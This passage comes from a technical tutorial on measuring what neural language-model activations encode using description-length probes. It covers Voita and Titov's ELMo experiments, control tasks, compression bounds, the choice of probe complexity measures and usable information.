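The implied decoder cost needs more care in this case. If the final probe memorises all 1,000 coin tosses, its data cost is zero and the whole 1,180 bits count as decoder. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, subtract the final model's loss on new data instead. Their measure is

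EDL = L(online) − n × (the final model's held-out loss per label).

If the held-out loss is still 1.2 bits per label, the excess description length is 1,180 − 1,200 = −20 bits, which is close to zero. For random labels, its expected value is provably zero. In the first example, a held-out loss of 0.2 bits per label would give 330 − 200 = 130 bits. Subtracting the held-out loss counts only the information that helps with new examples, so a researcher looking for memorisation needs to subtract the training loss instead, which counts everything the probe stored.

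### Real and random labels on ELMo

Voita and Titov tested both codes on ELMo, the 2018 language model that Hewitt and Liang had used. The experiment shows how the measure behaves, though ELMo is long out of date. Voita and Titov kept the part-of-speech task and control task, with 950,028 training tokens. They deliberately chose a probe that Hewitt and Liang had found unselective, an MLP with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. Layer 0 in the table holds ELMo's word vectors, which don't depend on context. Accuracies are in per cent and code lengths in thousands of bits (kbits).

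| Layer | Accuracy: real / control | Variational code: real / control | Online code: real / control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 / 96.3 | 163 / 267 | 173 / 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 85 / 470 | 96 / 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 103 / 612 | 115 / 717 |

Accuracy is misleading at layer 0, where the probe predicts the random tags better than the real ones. This is presumably because a word vector is enough to look up a memorised tag but doesn't show whether "fish" is a noun or a verb in a given sentence. The code lengths rank the tasks correctly. The variational code for the random tags is 1.6 times as long as the code for the real tags at layer 0, and 5.5 times as long at layer 1.

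The variational probes also show where the extra bits go. Their prior favours weights of zero, so training removes neurons that aren't worth their cost. Each probe started with 1,024 inputs and two hidden layers of 1,000 units, and ended up with the following sizes (inputs, first hidden layer, second hidden layer):

| Layer | Real task | Control task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 406, 33, 49 | 427, 214, 137 |
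| 1 | 664, 55, 35 | 824, 272, 260 |
| 2 | 750, 75, 41 | 815, 308, 481 |

At layer 1, the probe for real tags keeps about 40,000 of its two million weights, and the probe for random tags keeps about 307,000. The probe size here is set during training, whereas Hewitt and Liang had to search for a suitable size by hand.

The random tags still compress well. At layer 1, the uniform code takes about 5,100 kbits and the code for the random tags takes 470 kbits, an elevenfold compression. At layer 0, the compression is nineteenfold. The probe can learn the random tags because each word keeps its tag throughout the text. A researcher who compared her code only with the uniform code would conclude that ELMo represents the random tags. She can detect the false finding only by comparing the code lengths for the random and real tags, so description length doesn't replace the control task.

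Voita and Titov repeated the experiment with ten probes that had one or two hidden layers of 50 to 1,000 units. At layer 0, eight of the ten were more accurate on the control task, but the variational and online codes were both shorter for the real tags with every probe. Code lengths for the real tags varied little between probes, ranging at layer 1 from 82 to 85 kbits for the variational code and from 87 to 96 for the online code. The control task's code lengths varied much more, with the online code at layer 1 ranging from 477 kbits for a large probe to 790 for a small one. The choice of probe therefore affects the ratio between the two tasks' code lengths but not which task has the shorter code.

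Across five random seeds, the ranking of the two layers by accuracy changed. With one seed, accuracy was 97.48% at layer 1 and 97.31% at layer 2. With another, it was 97.38% and 97.48%. The code lengths for the two layers stayed well apart, which makes them more repeatable than accuracy, though nobody has independently established which layer represents part of speech better.

The close agreement between the codes was a surprise. In *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018), Blier and Ollivier compressed the labels of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, to 4.10 kbits with an online code, but their variational code was six times as long. Voita and Titov suggest that the earlier variational method may have caused this gap. A variational code can be long because the training method failed to find a short description, even though one exists.

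### Trained and untrained networks

In a second set of experiments, Voita and Titov compared ELMo with a copy that kept its trained word vectors but had random weights in the layers above. They used seven tasks. Besides part of speech, the probes had to label phrases, grammatical relations between words, named entities, semantic roles (such as who performs an action) and relations between nouns, and to judge whether two expressions refer to the same thing (coreference). These are the results for layer 1, with code lengths in kbits:

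| Task | Accuracy: trained / untrained | Variational code: trained / untrained | Online code: trained / untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 97.8 / 95.7 | 209 / 273 | 192 / 294 |
| Phrases | 86.4 / 77.6 | 603 / 877 | 570 / 1,081 |
| Grammatical relations | 94.0 / 90.3 | 80 / 103 | 74 / 106 |
| Named entities | 95.0 / 93.5 | 27 / 34 | 27 / 35 |
| Semantic roles | 91.9 / 84.4 | 228 / 306 | 212 / 365 |
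| Coreference | 92.9 / 90.7 | 50.3 / 54.5 | 51 / 65 |
| Relations between nouns | 75.2 / 69.1 | 8.0 / 9.7 | 8.8 / 11.8 |

Both codes are shorter for the trained network on every task. But the variational code still compresses the part-of-speech tags 41-fold with the partly untrained network, compared with 54-fold with the trained one. Taken alone, a 41-fold compression would look like strong evidence that the layer had learned grammar.

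Some of this comes from the word vectors, which compress the tags 23-fold by themselves, and the rest comes from the random layers, which mix in neighbouring words. Voita and Titov write that the gain from context is at least twice as large in the trained network. This holds at layer 1 under the online code. Under the variational code, however, the compression ratio for part-of-speech tags rises by 18 with random layers and by 31 with trained ones, which is less than twice as much. For coreference, the random layers lengthen the online code from 60 kbits with the word vectors alone to 65 kbits.

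Coreference at layer 2 is an exception to the main result. The variational code is shorter for the untrained network (54.3 kbits) than for the trained one (56.8 kbits), while the online code is shorter for the trained network (55 kbits against 65). The variational probe may be the cause of this disagreement. Its accuracy on the trained network was only 90.3%, compared with 92.2% for an ordinary probe, but the two probes were about equally accurate on the untrained network. Computing both codes is a useful check for such failures.

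The pruned probes are also hardly smaller for the trained network than for the untrained one. For part of speech at layer 1, the probe kept 42 and 172 hidden units on the trained network and 50 and 228 on the untrained one. For phrases at layer 2, the probe on the untrained network was smaller. The number of surviving neurons clearly distinguished real tags from random ones, but it barely distinguishes a trained network from one with untrained upper layers. Researchers therefore need to include an untrained network in the comparison even when they penalize the decoder's complexity.

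### Uses in 2025 and 2026

In recent examples of published probing work, researchers use the online code more often than the variational one. *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models* (2025) used it to measure how well models that inflect words encode features of speech sounds, and reported the uniform code length divided by the online code length. *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (2025) used it to study information about gender.

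*Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026) applied the online code to Chronos, a model that forecasts time series. It set a strict standard that control labels should not compress, meaning that their code should be about as long as the uniform code or longer. Every probe that Voita and Titov tested on ELMo would fail this standard, because their control task gives a word the same random tag each time it appears. The standard suits labels that are chosen at random for each example.

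Researchers have also applied the method beyond activations. Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, tested methods that mark which words of a text influenced a model's answer. They trained a probe to predict, from the five highest importance scores, whether the model had answered from the supplied text or from memory. They measured the length of the online code in bits per example, and also estimated mutual information, though they considered that estimate prone to overfitting. Donoway and colleagues propose their version for fine-tuning, to help tell whether further training brings out an ability a model already had or teaches it a new one.

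Description length has not become the standard guard against false findings. *Excess Separability* (2026), which probes language models for signs that they saw a benchmark during training, cites Voita and Titov but relies on a random-label task and the best classifier that uses only surface differences between the texts. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) also cites them and runs controls with random labels and random directions.

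### Practical choices

The online code is easier for a researcher who already has a working probe, because she only has to retrain it on larger and larger portions of the data. The variational code requires a different kind of probe and loss, but it produces a pruned probe that she can inspect.

**Blocks.** Voita and Titov ended their first block after 0.1% of the data, then roughly doubled the portion each time until it covered everything, which made eleven blocks. With this doubling, the ten probes used for coding train on about as many examples in total as one probe on the full data set. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* also recommends blocks that grow exponentially, since the loss usually falls in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of data. The first block should be small, because encoding it takes the same number of bits for any network. In the ELMo experiment it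 held about 950 tokens and took about 5 of the 96 kbits at layer 1, whereas in the invented example it took 100 of the 330 bits. But if the first block is so small that it lacks some labels, the next probe may give those labels a probability close to zero, and encoding them when they appear then takes many bits. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* mentions adding a small artificial count to every label at the start, which prevents infinite code lengths.

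Bornschein, Li and Hutter (2022), in *Sequential Learning Of Neural Networks for Prequential MDL*, compared training in blocks with training a network continuously as data arrive while rehearsing earlier examples. Continuous training did well for the same amount of computing, and it gave much shorter codes for several image data sets than earlier work had. Simply continuing from the previous block's weights is riskier because it often makes predictions on new data worse than starting afresh, according to *Prequential MDL for Causal Structure Learning with Neural Networks* (2021).

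Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, found that the online code can favour different layers depending on the number of labelled examples. On the ELMo part-of-speech task, the code for layer 1 was 14% longer than the code for layer 0 with 461 examples, but 43% shorter with 474,838.

They also describe an artificial case in which one set of activations contains a noisy copy of the label and another contains only the raw input, a string of d bits. The label is 1 if a hidden subset of those bits has an odd number of ones. With few examples, the noisy copy gives the shorter code. With many more than d examples, the probe can learn the hidden rule exactly and compute the label itself, so the raw input gives the shorter code, even counting the bits needed to learn the rule.

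Whitney and colleagues propose choosing a target loss in advance and adding up only the loss above it. They call this sum the surplus description length. With a target of 0.2 bits per label, the surplus in the 1,000-label example is 80 + 30 + 20 + 0 = 130 bits, and it stays at 130 if more labels arrive at the same loss. If the probe never reaches the target, the researcher can report only a lower bound on the surplus, as happened for ELMo's layer 0 even with all the examples. She can also report the ordinary online code at several data sizes and check whether the ranking changes.

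The length of the online code depends on the order of the examples and on training settings such as the learning rate. Donoway and colleagues recommend using the same order in every comparison or averaging over several orders. If the researcher tries ten settings and reports the shortest code, she should add log2 10, or about 3.3 bits, to tell the receiver which one to use. This is negligible for a data set of a million tokens but may matter for one with a few dozen labels.

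A probe is calibrated if its 80% predictions are right about 80% of the time. Large networks can overfit badly on the small early blocks, so their predictions there are often overconfident. *Prequential MDL for Causal Structure Learning with Neural Networks* found that a simple correction to the network's confidence was surprisingly effective against this. Bornschein and colleagues developed a correction for continuous learning. The researcher must make such adjustments, and decide when to stop training, using only labels that the receiver already has, or else count the bits needed to send the extra labels. A quick check is to run the code on coin-toss labels. Any bits beyond the uniform code, like the 180 in the example, show how much overconfidence lengthens the code.

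Researchers should report the decoder's code length and the data's code length separately, because their sum can hide important differences between probes. A total of 330 bits might consist of 180 bits for errors and 150 for the decoder, or of 20 bits for errors and 310 for the decoder. The second probe is almost perfectly accurate, but it has taken far more information from the labels and may have memorised much of the answer. For an online code, researchers should also state whether they estimated the decoder's code length from the loss on training data or on new data.

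The uniform code can be too easy a baseline when one label is common. If 90% of the tokens are nouns, a probe that ignores the activations and learns only this proportion needs about 0.47 bits per label, which compresses the labels more than twofold. The report should therefore give the code length based on label frequencies alone, as well as the code lengths for the control task and for an untrained network. These should come from the same probe, blocks and seeds as the main result.

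## What a short code proves and what it leaves open

If a code is even 20 bits shorter than the uniform code, the labels are almost certainly not independent random draws. This holds for a decoder of any size and for any activations. But a short code rules out only independent random draws. Random labels still compress if they repeat, and a short code does not show whether the network or the decoder computed the concept.

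### The chance of compressing random labels

Suppose each of n labels is an independent draw from K equally likely values. There are K^n possible label sequences, and the uniform code takes U = n × log2 K bits for any of them. Fix the activations x and a code with lengths L(y | x) before drawing the labels y. Then, for any k,

probability that L(y | x) ≤ U − k is at most 2^(−k).

The proof uses only the Kraft inequality, by which the values of 2^(−L) for all possible sequences add up to at most 1. A sequence that saves at least k bits adds at least 2^(−(U − k)) = 2^k / K^n to that sum, so at most K^n / 2^k sequences can save that much. Each has probability 1 / K^n, so their total probability is at most 2^(−k).

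Grünwald's *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* reaches the same result by counting. There are only two descriptions one bit long and four two bits long, so very few sequences can have short descriptions. The probability of saving 20 bits by chance is less than one in a million. For the noun probe's 4,000 labels, 20 bits is half a per cent of the uniform code. A decoder would save about that much if it assigned each prediction a probability of 54% and was right 54% of the time on labels it had not yet seen.

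*Entropy Concentration and the Empirical Coding Game* (2008) calls this the no-hypercompression inequality, citing Grünwald's 2007 book on minimum description length, and gives a more general form. If labels come from any distribution P, a code based on another distribution Q saves at least k bits over the code based on P with probability at most 2^(−k). The ratio Q(y) / P(y) averages at most 1 when the label sequence y comes from P, so by Markov's inequality it reaches 2^k with probability at most 2^(−k). The uniform code is the case where P makes all sequences equally likely.

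The proof doesn't depend on the size of the decoder. A two-part code divides a total probability of 1 among all the probes it might send, so in a larger family the average probe gets a smaller share and a longer description. In an online code, each probe is trained only on earlier labels, and its probabilities for the next block add up to 1. A variational code is never shorter than a code that averages the predictions of all probes, weighted by the prior, and that code also satisfies the Kraft inequality. A probe with a billion weights can fit 4,000 coin tosses perfectly, but it is no more likely than a small probe to save 20 bits on them.

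Savings are far larger than 20 bits on the data sets researchers usually probe. The smallest task Voita and Titov tested had 6,851 labels with 19 possible values, and every code they computed for it saved at least 13,000 bits. The inequality is more useful for small data sets and for searches through many concepts.

### Paying for a search

A researcher who tests 1,000 concepts in each of 32 layers has 32,000 chances to find a short code. The probability that at least one test saves k bits on random labels is at most 32,000 × 2^(−k), even if the tests are not independent. With k = 20, this bound is about 3%, compared with about one in a million for a single test. To get back to one in a million, she has to add log2 32,000, or about 15 bits, to the code length of her best result, which must therefore save about 35 bits before the correction.

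If a probe's layer or training settings were chosen from M options, the code must also tell the receiver which option to use. Grünwald shows that this takes log2 M bits. A choice among M concepts is different because each concept has its own labels, but adding up the probabilities across the concepts gives the same log2 M bits.

This is the usual correction for multiple tests, expressed in bits. It is much easier to apply here than in the statistical test against randomised networks, where a stricter threshold requires more networks. Each extra bit saved halves the probability of a chance result, so a search a thousand times larger requires saving only 10 more bits.

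The options don't need codes of equal length. If the researcher expects to find the concept in one particular layer, she can give that layer half the total probability and divide the rest equally among the other 31. Specifying the expected layer then takes 1 bit, and specifying any other layer takes about 6. She must choose these probabilities before looking at the results. If she doesn't know how many settings she will try, she can number them in advance and use a code for whole numbers that Grünwald describes, which takes 2 × log2 j + 1 bits for the number j. The first setting then takes 1 bit, the tenth about 7.6 and the thousandth about 21.

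### When the guarantee fails

**The researcher chooses the code after seeing the labels.** Grünwald points out that someone who has already seen the data can always design a code that sends them as the single digit 1. Researchers do milder versions of this when they adjust the prior, the stopping rule or the set of examples until the total code length falls. If there were M possible adjustments, adding log2 M bits to the total restores the guarantee, provided M includes the options they would have tried if the first results had disappointed them. Continuous adjustments are harder to count. For example, a researcher could centre the prior on the weights of a probe that has already trained on the labels, and the decoder would then take almost no bits to send, even if the labels were random. It is safer to settle such choices on one set of labels and calculate the code length on another.

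**The labels are not equally common.** A decoder can then save bits without using the activations, as in the earlier example where 90% of the tokens were nouns. Pimentel and colleagues' English training data had 203,762 tokens and 16 parts of speech. A uniform code takes 4 bits per token, while a code based only on the label frequencies takes 3.61, which saves about 79,000 bits in total.

The guarantee holds again if the researcher measures the saving against a code based on the label frequencies. She usually has to estimate those frequencies from the same labels, but this cannot exaggerate her result, because the observed frequencies give the shortest code of any that treats the labels as independent draws with fixed frequencies. If her probe's code is k bits shorter than that one, it is also at least k bits shorter than the code based on the true frequencies, so the general form of the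 inequality applies.

**The labels depend on one another.** Suppose 4,000 tokens come from 100 documents, and a coin toss for each document decides the label of all 40 of its tokens, so there are only 100 random choices. A decoder that can recognise the documents needs only one bit for each, which saves up to 3,900 bits minus the bits needed to recognise them. The inequality for independent labels doesn't apply here; it would give a saving of 3,900 bits a probability of at most 2^(−3,900).

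Shuffling the tokens before computing an online code makes this problem worse, because most documents then appear in several blocks. Keeping each document within one block removes the average saving on random labels, but a lucky guess can still save many bits on one long document, so the probability bound doesn't hold. The researcher can restore the bound by using one label per document, or by comparing her code with one that encodes each document's label only once.

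### Random labels that repeat

Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech control task has the same kind of dependence, because every occurrence of a word has the same random tag. A probe can memorise these tags in a lookup table whose length is easy to calculate.

In the bottom layer of ELMo, each word has the same vector in every sentence. The sender can therefore send a tag only the first time each vector appears, and the receiver reuses that tag whenever the vector appears again. For n tokens, V distinct words and K possible tags, this code takes V × log2 K bits, which is (n − V) × log2 K fewer than the uniform code. It is shorter whenever at least one word repeats.

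The Penn Treebank training text has 950,028 tokens and roughly 44,000 distinct words. With 45 tags, each tag takes log2 45, or about 5.49 bits:

| Code for the random tags | Calculation | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform code | 950,028 × 5.49 | about 5,217,000 |
| Lookup table | 44,000 × 5.49 | about 242,000 |
| Saving | 906,028 × 5.49 | about 4,976,000 |

The lookup table compresses an arbitrary concept almost 22-fold. Hewitt and Liang drew the random tags in the same proportions as the real ones, so an ideal table would be even shorter because it could give common tags shorter codewords. Voita and Titov measured a variational code of 267,000 bits for these tags at layer 0, which is only slightly longer than the simple table.

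This is consistent with the inequality because the random tags involve about 44,000 independent choices, one per word, rather than 950,028. If P describes how the tags were drawn, the code based on P is the lookup table, and no code fixed in advance is likely to beat it by more than a few bits. The lookup table is therefore a more informative baseline than the uniform code for a concept that might be an arbitrary list of words.

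In higher layers, a word's vector changes with its context, so the decoder also has to identify the word. The lookup table stays the same length, but identifying the words makes the total code longer. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that probes did much worse on random word labels when the network was random too, since a lookup table is useful only if the decoder can tell the words apart.

A researcher can also put all occurrences of a word in the same block of the online code, so that memorizing a table of words and their tags doesn't shorten the code. No probe is then trained on a word's random tag before predicting it, so the control labels should, on average, compress no further than their frequencies allow. A real concept can still compress if words of the same kind have similar activations. Ravichander and colleagues took a similar precaution with tense-carrying words. The drawback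 is that the code no longer measures how well the activations distinguish between uses of a word already in the probe's training data, such as "fish" as a noun and as a verb.

### Short codes from untrained networks

A concept that follows a real rule, such as part of speech, can have a short code even if the network learned nothing about it in training. If an untrained network preserves its input, a decoder can use any regularity in the text that is still readable from the activations.

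Pimentel and colleagues use the data-processing inequality to prove that activations hold the same information as the sentence. Under this inequality, applying a function to a variable cannot add information about a label. The activations are a function of the sentence, so they hold no more information about its grammar than the sentence does. If every sentence gives different activations, the sentence is also a function of the activations, so it holds no more information than they do, and the two amounts are equal. The proof does not depend on the network being trained.

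Voita and Titov show that the average saving over a code based on label frequencies cannot exceed the mutual information between the activations and the labels. This limit is the same for a trained network and an untrained one if both preserve the input. Their code lengths can then differ only because one network's activations need a longer decoder or because the probes on them fall further short of the limit.

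Training can account for a small part of the total saving in code length. For part of speech, the uniform code took about 11.3 million bits. Training ELMo's upper layers shortened the variational code at layer 1 from 273,000 to 209,000 bits. That reduction was about 0.6% of the total saving over the uniform code.

The difference in bits is more informative than the compression ratio, which depends on the size of the data set. Suppose a decoder for the untrained network needs 50,000 more bits than one for the trained network, because it has to store grammatical rules, but predicts the tags equally well. As the researcher adds labels, the difference will stay near 50,000 bits while the total saving keeps growing. With enough labels, the two networks will have almost the same compression ratio, even though the untrained network's decoder still has to store the extra rules.

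If the labels had been drawn from the probabilities given by the probe on the untrained network, the chance of this 64,000-bit difference would be at most 2^(−64,000). The inequality therefore rules out that the labels were drawn this way, which nobody supposes, but it does not show that training made the difference. Another untrained network, with different random weights, might also beat the first by thousands of bits. To attribute the difference to training, a researcher needs the spread of code lengths among several random networks, as in the test against randomised networks.

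### Linear probes can have long codes

Linear probes on wide activations have thousands of weights, although researchers often treat them as the simple option. A common textbook estimate is that encoding each weight takes half of log2 n bits, where n is the number of examples. The data typically determine a weight to within about 1/√n, so finer digits would be wasted. Choosing among about √n distinguishable values takes log2 √n bits, which is half of log2 n.

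For 10,000 examples, this comes to 6.64 bits per weight. Encoding a linear probe on all 4,096 dimensions takes about 27,200 bits, while the uniform code for 10,000 binary labels takes 10,000. Even if the probe made no errors, its code would be almost three times as long as the uniform code.

A probe that uses only 50 of the dimensions takes far fewer bits to describe. The sender needs about 385 bits to say which 50 (the logarithm of the number of ways to choose them) and 332 bits for their weights, about 720 in total. A small nonlinear probe on those 50 dimensions can also take fewer bits than a linear probe on all of them. The table gives the number of bits for each probe with 10,000 examples, leaving out the constants that the probes add. The last column shows how many balanced two-valued labels each probe would need before it saved any bits, if it were right 88% of the time and well calibrated.

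| Probe | Choosing dimensions (bits) | Weights (bits) | Total (bits) | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, all 4,096 dimensions | 0 | 27,200 | 27,200 | about 70,000 |
| Linear, 50 chosen dimensions | 385 | 332 | about 720 | about 1,400 |
| MLP with 10 hidden units, 50 chosen dimensions | 385 | 3,390 | about 3,800 | about 7,800 |

The estimate is an approximation for large samples, and 10,000 examples are not many for 4,096 weights. We can check it with Cover's count of labellings. The receiver has the activations, so he could in principle list every labelling that a flat boundary can produce, and the sender could then send a position in that list instead of the weights. For 10,000 points in general position in 4,096 dimensions, the position takes about 9,760 bits. This is much less than the estimated 27,200, but only about 240 bits less than the 10,000 needed to send the labels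 directly. A perfect fit would therefore be enough to rule out labels made by coin tosses, but the decoder would still account for nearly the whole message.

A well-chosen prior can shorten the code much further. The MLP that Voita and Titov used on ELMo started with about two million weights. At 9.9 bits each (half of log2 950,028), the weights would take more than 20 million bits, four times the length of the uniform code. With a prior that favoured weights of zero, the whole variational code at layer 1 took only 85,000 bits.

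A concept may still be present when a dense linear probe saves no bits, because the code may be a poor match for the way the network stores it. For example, rotating the activations can spread a concept from 50 dimensions across all 4,096. An ordinary linear probe can undo the rotation, but the 720-bit probe would no longer work, and describing the same boundary in the new coordinates could take thousands of bits unless the sender and receiver had agreed on the rotation beforehand.

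## Choosing the decoder family and the rule for counting its size

A decoder's size depends on the programming language or prior used to describe it, and even on the units of the activations. These choices can change which of two networks seems to represent a concept better, so a researcher should make them before she sees any results and then check how much they affect the results.

### How the language changes the length

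Suppose two researchers each write a program that labels 10,000 words as nouns or not, and both programs produce the same labels. The first researcher uses an ordinary programming language, so her program has to include the answers, which take about 10,000 bits. The second uses a language with a built-in dictionary, and his program takes 50 bits.

Andrei Kolmogorov, one of the mathematicians who defined an object's complexity as the length of the shortest program that produces it, proved that the choice of language makes only a limited difference. For any two general-purpose languages A and B, there is a constant c such that, for every object x,

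K_A(x) ≤ K_B(x) + c,

where K_A(x) is the length of the shortest program for x in language A. To see why, write an interpreter for B in language A, meaning a program that reads B programs and runs them. Put it in front of the shortest B program for x, and the result is an A program for x. The constant c is therefore the length of the interpreter, which doesn't depend on x. This is the invariance theorem.

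The constant c hardly matters for an object of a billion bits, but decoders are often short. In the noun example, the interpreter has to contain the dictionary, so c is about 10,000 bits, or 200 times the length of the second program. Adding more labels doesn't help, because it doesn't change the size of c relative to the decoder.

The theorem does ensure that large differences in code length remain after a change of language. If two languages' code lengths for the same data never differ by more than c bits, switching languages can shrink a gap between two code lengths by at most 2c. If c is 10,000 bits, a gap of 64,000 bits, like the one between the trained and partly untrained ELMo, would still be at least 44,000.

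A program of L bits corresponds to a probability of 2^(−L), so choosing a language amounts to choosing a prior over decoders. A pretrained language model used as a decoder is like the language with the built-in dictionary, because it already contains knowledge of English. But most priors in probing cover only the weights of one kind of probe. They are not general-purpose languages, so the theorem doesn't limit how much they can differ.

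### Rescaling and rotating the activations

The variational code counts the bits for a probe's weights relative to a prior. If a probe has one weight and the prior is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a weight with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1 takes 3.3 bits. If the researcher divides all the activations by 10, the probe needs a weight with mean 10 and standard deviation 1 to make the same predictions, and that weight takes 72 bits. Larger divisors increase this number without limit. If the researcher instead multiplies the activations by 10, the weight takes 5.9 bits. Training might save bits by settling on a smaller weight with slightly worse predictions, but the score would still change even though the activations carry the same information.

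Rotation affects some measures of size and not others. A probe that chooses among many labels has a matrix of weights, with one row per label. The matrix's singular values measure how strongly it responds to different directions in the activations. The number of singular values above zero is its rank, and their sum is its nuclear norm. With a single row of weights, the rank is 1 and the nuclear norm is the row's ordinary length. Suppose a concept depends on only the first of two activations, and the probe's weights are 2 and 0:

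| Measure of size | Original | Activations divided by 10 | Activations rotated by 45° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of non-zero weights | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Sum of absolute weights | 2 | 20 | 2.83 |
| Nuclear norm | 2 | 20 | 2 |
| Rank | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The probe makes identical predictions in all three cases. Rank is the most stable measure but also the coarsest. A linear probe with one row of 4,096 weights has rank 1 no matter how many arbitrary labels it has memorised.

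Whether a rotation should count toward the decoder's size depends on the claim being tested. A network's next layer usually multiplies the activations by a weight matrix, which can include a rotation without extra computation, so a penalty on non-zero weights may count a rotation that makes no difference to the network. The penalty is more reasonable when the claim is about individual neurons.

Standardising the activations removes the effect of units. In an experiment with images of handwritten digits, Whitney and colleagues gave each set of activations a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 before probing. Whitening also removes the correlations between activations. If the penalty is the nuclear norm, the score after whitening is unaffected by any invertible linear change to the original activations. But whitening magnifies directions in which the activations barely vary, and these may be mostly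 noise.

### What happens when only simplicity counts

In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) tested how much the measure of size affects probing results. They compared BERT with three much simpler ways of representing a word, none of which uses context. The first was fastText's pretrained word vectors. The second gave each word a fixed random vector. The third was a one-hot code, which only identifies the word, and which they mapped to a vector trained along with the probe. They used five languages and two tasks, labelling parts of speech and labelling the grammatical relation between two given words.

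For each combination of language, task and representation, they trained 50 linear probes with different penalties on the nuclear norm and 50 with different limits on the rank. They also trained 50 probs with up to five hidden layers, and measured the size of each by training the same kind of probe on randomly shuffled labels and recording its training accuracy. Unlike Hewitt and Liang's control task, this shuffling gives the same word different labels in different places, so the probe has to memorise individual tokens.

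They concluded that anyone judging by simplicity alone would have to say that one-hot codes and random vectors almost always encode more grammar than BERT, which they called nonsensical. The result is understandable for parts of speech, because a very simple probe can use little more than the word's identity. A lookup table of each word's most common label in the training text was right for 86% of English tokens and for 72% to 87% across the five languages.

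The one-hot code also had an unfair advantage. Its word vectors changed during training, but the penalty, as defined, covers only the probe's weight matrix. The vectors could therefore store each word's part of speech without increasing the penalty, and they could grow larger, letting the weights stay small. A full description length would count these vectors as part of the decoder.

To fix this, they reported the whole trade-off between simplicity and accuracy. A probe is Pareto optimal if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate, and the Pareto frontier is the curve through all such probes. They summarised the frontier by its hypervolume, which is the area under it. Dividing this area by the range of sizes gives the average of the best accuracy available at each size. The table gives hypervolumes for BERT and fastText, with BERT first. The last column is for full dependency parsing,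 a harder task in which the probe must find the word that each word in a sentence depends on.

| Language | Parts of speech, nuclear norm | Parts of speech, rank | Parts of speech, label-shuffling | Full parsing, label-shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 0.85 / 0.86 | 0.78 / 0.76 | 0.71 / 0.70 | 0.45 / 0.35 |
| English | 0.91 / 0.87 | 0.80 / 0.77 | 0.79 / 0.75 | 0.57 / 0.40 |
| Finnish | 0.86 / 0.90 | 0.80 / 0.78 | 0.71 / 0.71 | 0.51 / 0.38 |
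| Marathi | 0.80 / 0.78 | 0.74 / 0.70 | 0.50 / 0.57 | 0.25 / 0.27 |
| Turkish | 0.84 / 0.88 | 0.75 / 0.76 | 0.67 / 0.69 | 0.39 / 0.35 |

For Finnish parts of speech, fastText leads by 0.04 under the nuclear norm and BERT leads by 0.02 under rank, even though both columns use linear probes on the same data. The leader changes in the same way for Basque, by smaller margins, and it changes for Marathi under label-shuffling. Some of these differences may be noise. Still, a researcher who tried only one measure would have reported a clear winner for Finnish without knowing that the result depended on the measure.

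Across the two simpler tasks, five languages and three measures, random vectors beat BERT on hypervolume in only one of 30 comparisons (Marathi parts of speech under label-shuffling, by 0.52 to 0.50), and one-hot codes never beat it. The advantage of random vectors therefore holds only for very simple probes, and averaging over the whole frontier largely removes it. But the hypervolume depends on where the range of sizes ends, and the nuclear norm has no natural upper limit. The researchers cut it off at 400 and advise against reporting the hypervolume without the curve.

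On full parsing, BERT scored clearly higher than fastText in Basque, English and Finnish, and 0.04 higher in Turkish. Marathi was the exception, perhaps because its training text has only about 3,000 words. In English, the one-hot code scored 0.32 and BERT scored 0.57. Even on this harder task, the one-hot code still came first among the simplest probes when the team used the nuclear norm to measure complexity.

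Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues adopted label-shuffling partly because a researcher can always choose a prior that favours the probes she likes. Label-shuffling needs no prior, but the measured size of a probe still depends on its input as well as its design. When the team also shuffled the word order in the parsing task, the probes memorised far less.

### The case for the most accurate probe

A different response is to stop penalising size altogether. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, who criticised control tasks for punishing memorisation, argued that probing should measure the mutual information between the activations R and the label T:

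I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R).

H(T) is the uncertainty about the label, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty left after perfect use of the activations. A probe's average loss exceeds H(T | R) by the KL divergence between the true probabilities and the probe's, so the probe with the lowest loss gives the tightest lower bound on the mutual information.

For each estimate, they trained 50 MLP probes and kept the one with the lowest validation loss. For English parts of speech, the best probe on BERT gave a lower bound of 3.38 bits on the mutual information. A simpler probe with 0.27 bits more loss would have lowered that bound to 3.11 bits. For grammatical relation labels, BERT did better than fastText in all eleven languages they tested. The gain was largest in English, at 0.55 of 4.48 bits, and was only 0.05 bits in Turkish.

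The argument is a good reason not to conclude that a network lacks a concept because a weak probe failed to find it. It also suits someone who only wants an accurate detector and doesn't care which part of the system does the computation. But it cannot show that a network has organised its input in a useful way, because processing never adds information, so a trained layer can never have more mutual information with a concept than the raw text has.

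The reply is that ease of extraction is what matters. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues had called for a rigorous measure of it, and they pointed out that counting layers would not work because an MLP with one hidden layer can represent any function if the layer is wide enough. In a footnote, they named a theory of information for observers with limited computing power as a possible exception to the lack of such a measure.

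### Usable information

The theory comes from Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. The researcher first chooses a family V of allowed decoders, such as all linear probes. The family must include decoders that ignore the activations. Let H_V(Y) be the lowest average loss that any decoder in V can reach on the label Y without seeing the activations X, and H_V(Y | X) the lowest it can reach with them. The usable information is

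I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

Usable information equals ordinary mutual information if V contains every possible function, and can be much lower if V is smaller. An encrypted message has high mutual information with the sender's plans, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it, but it has almost no usable information for a reader who can't. Decrypting the message increases the usable information without adding to the mutual information. *Data Checklist* (2024), which uses the measure to test data sets, describes this as making existing information more usable.

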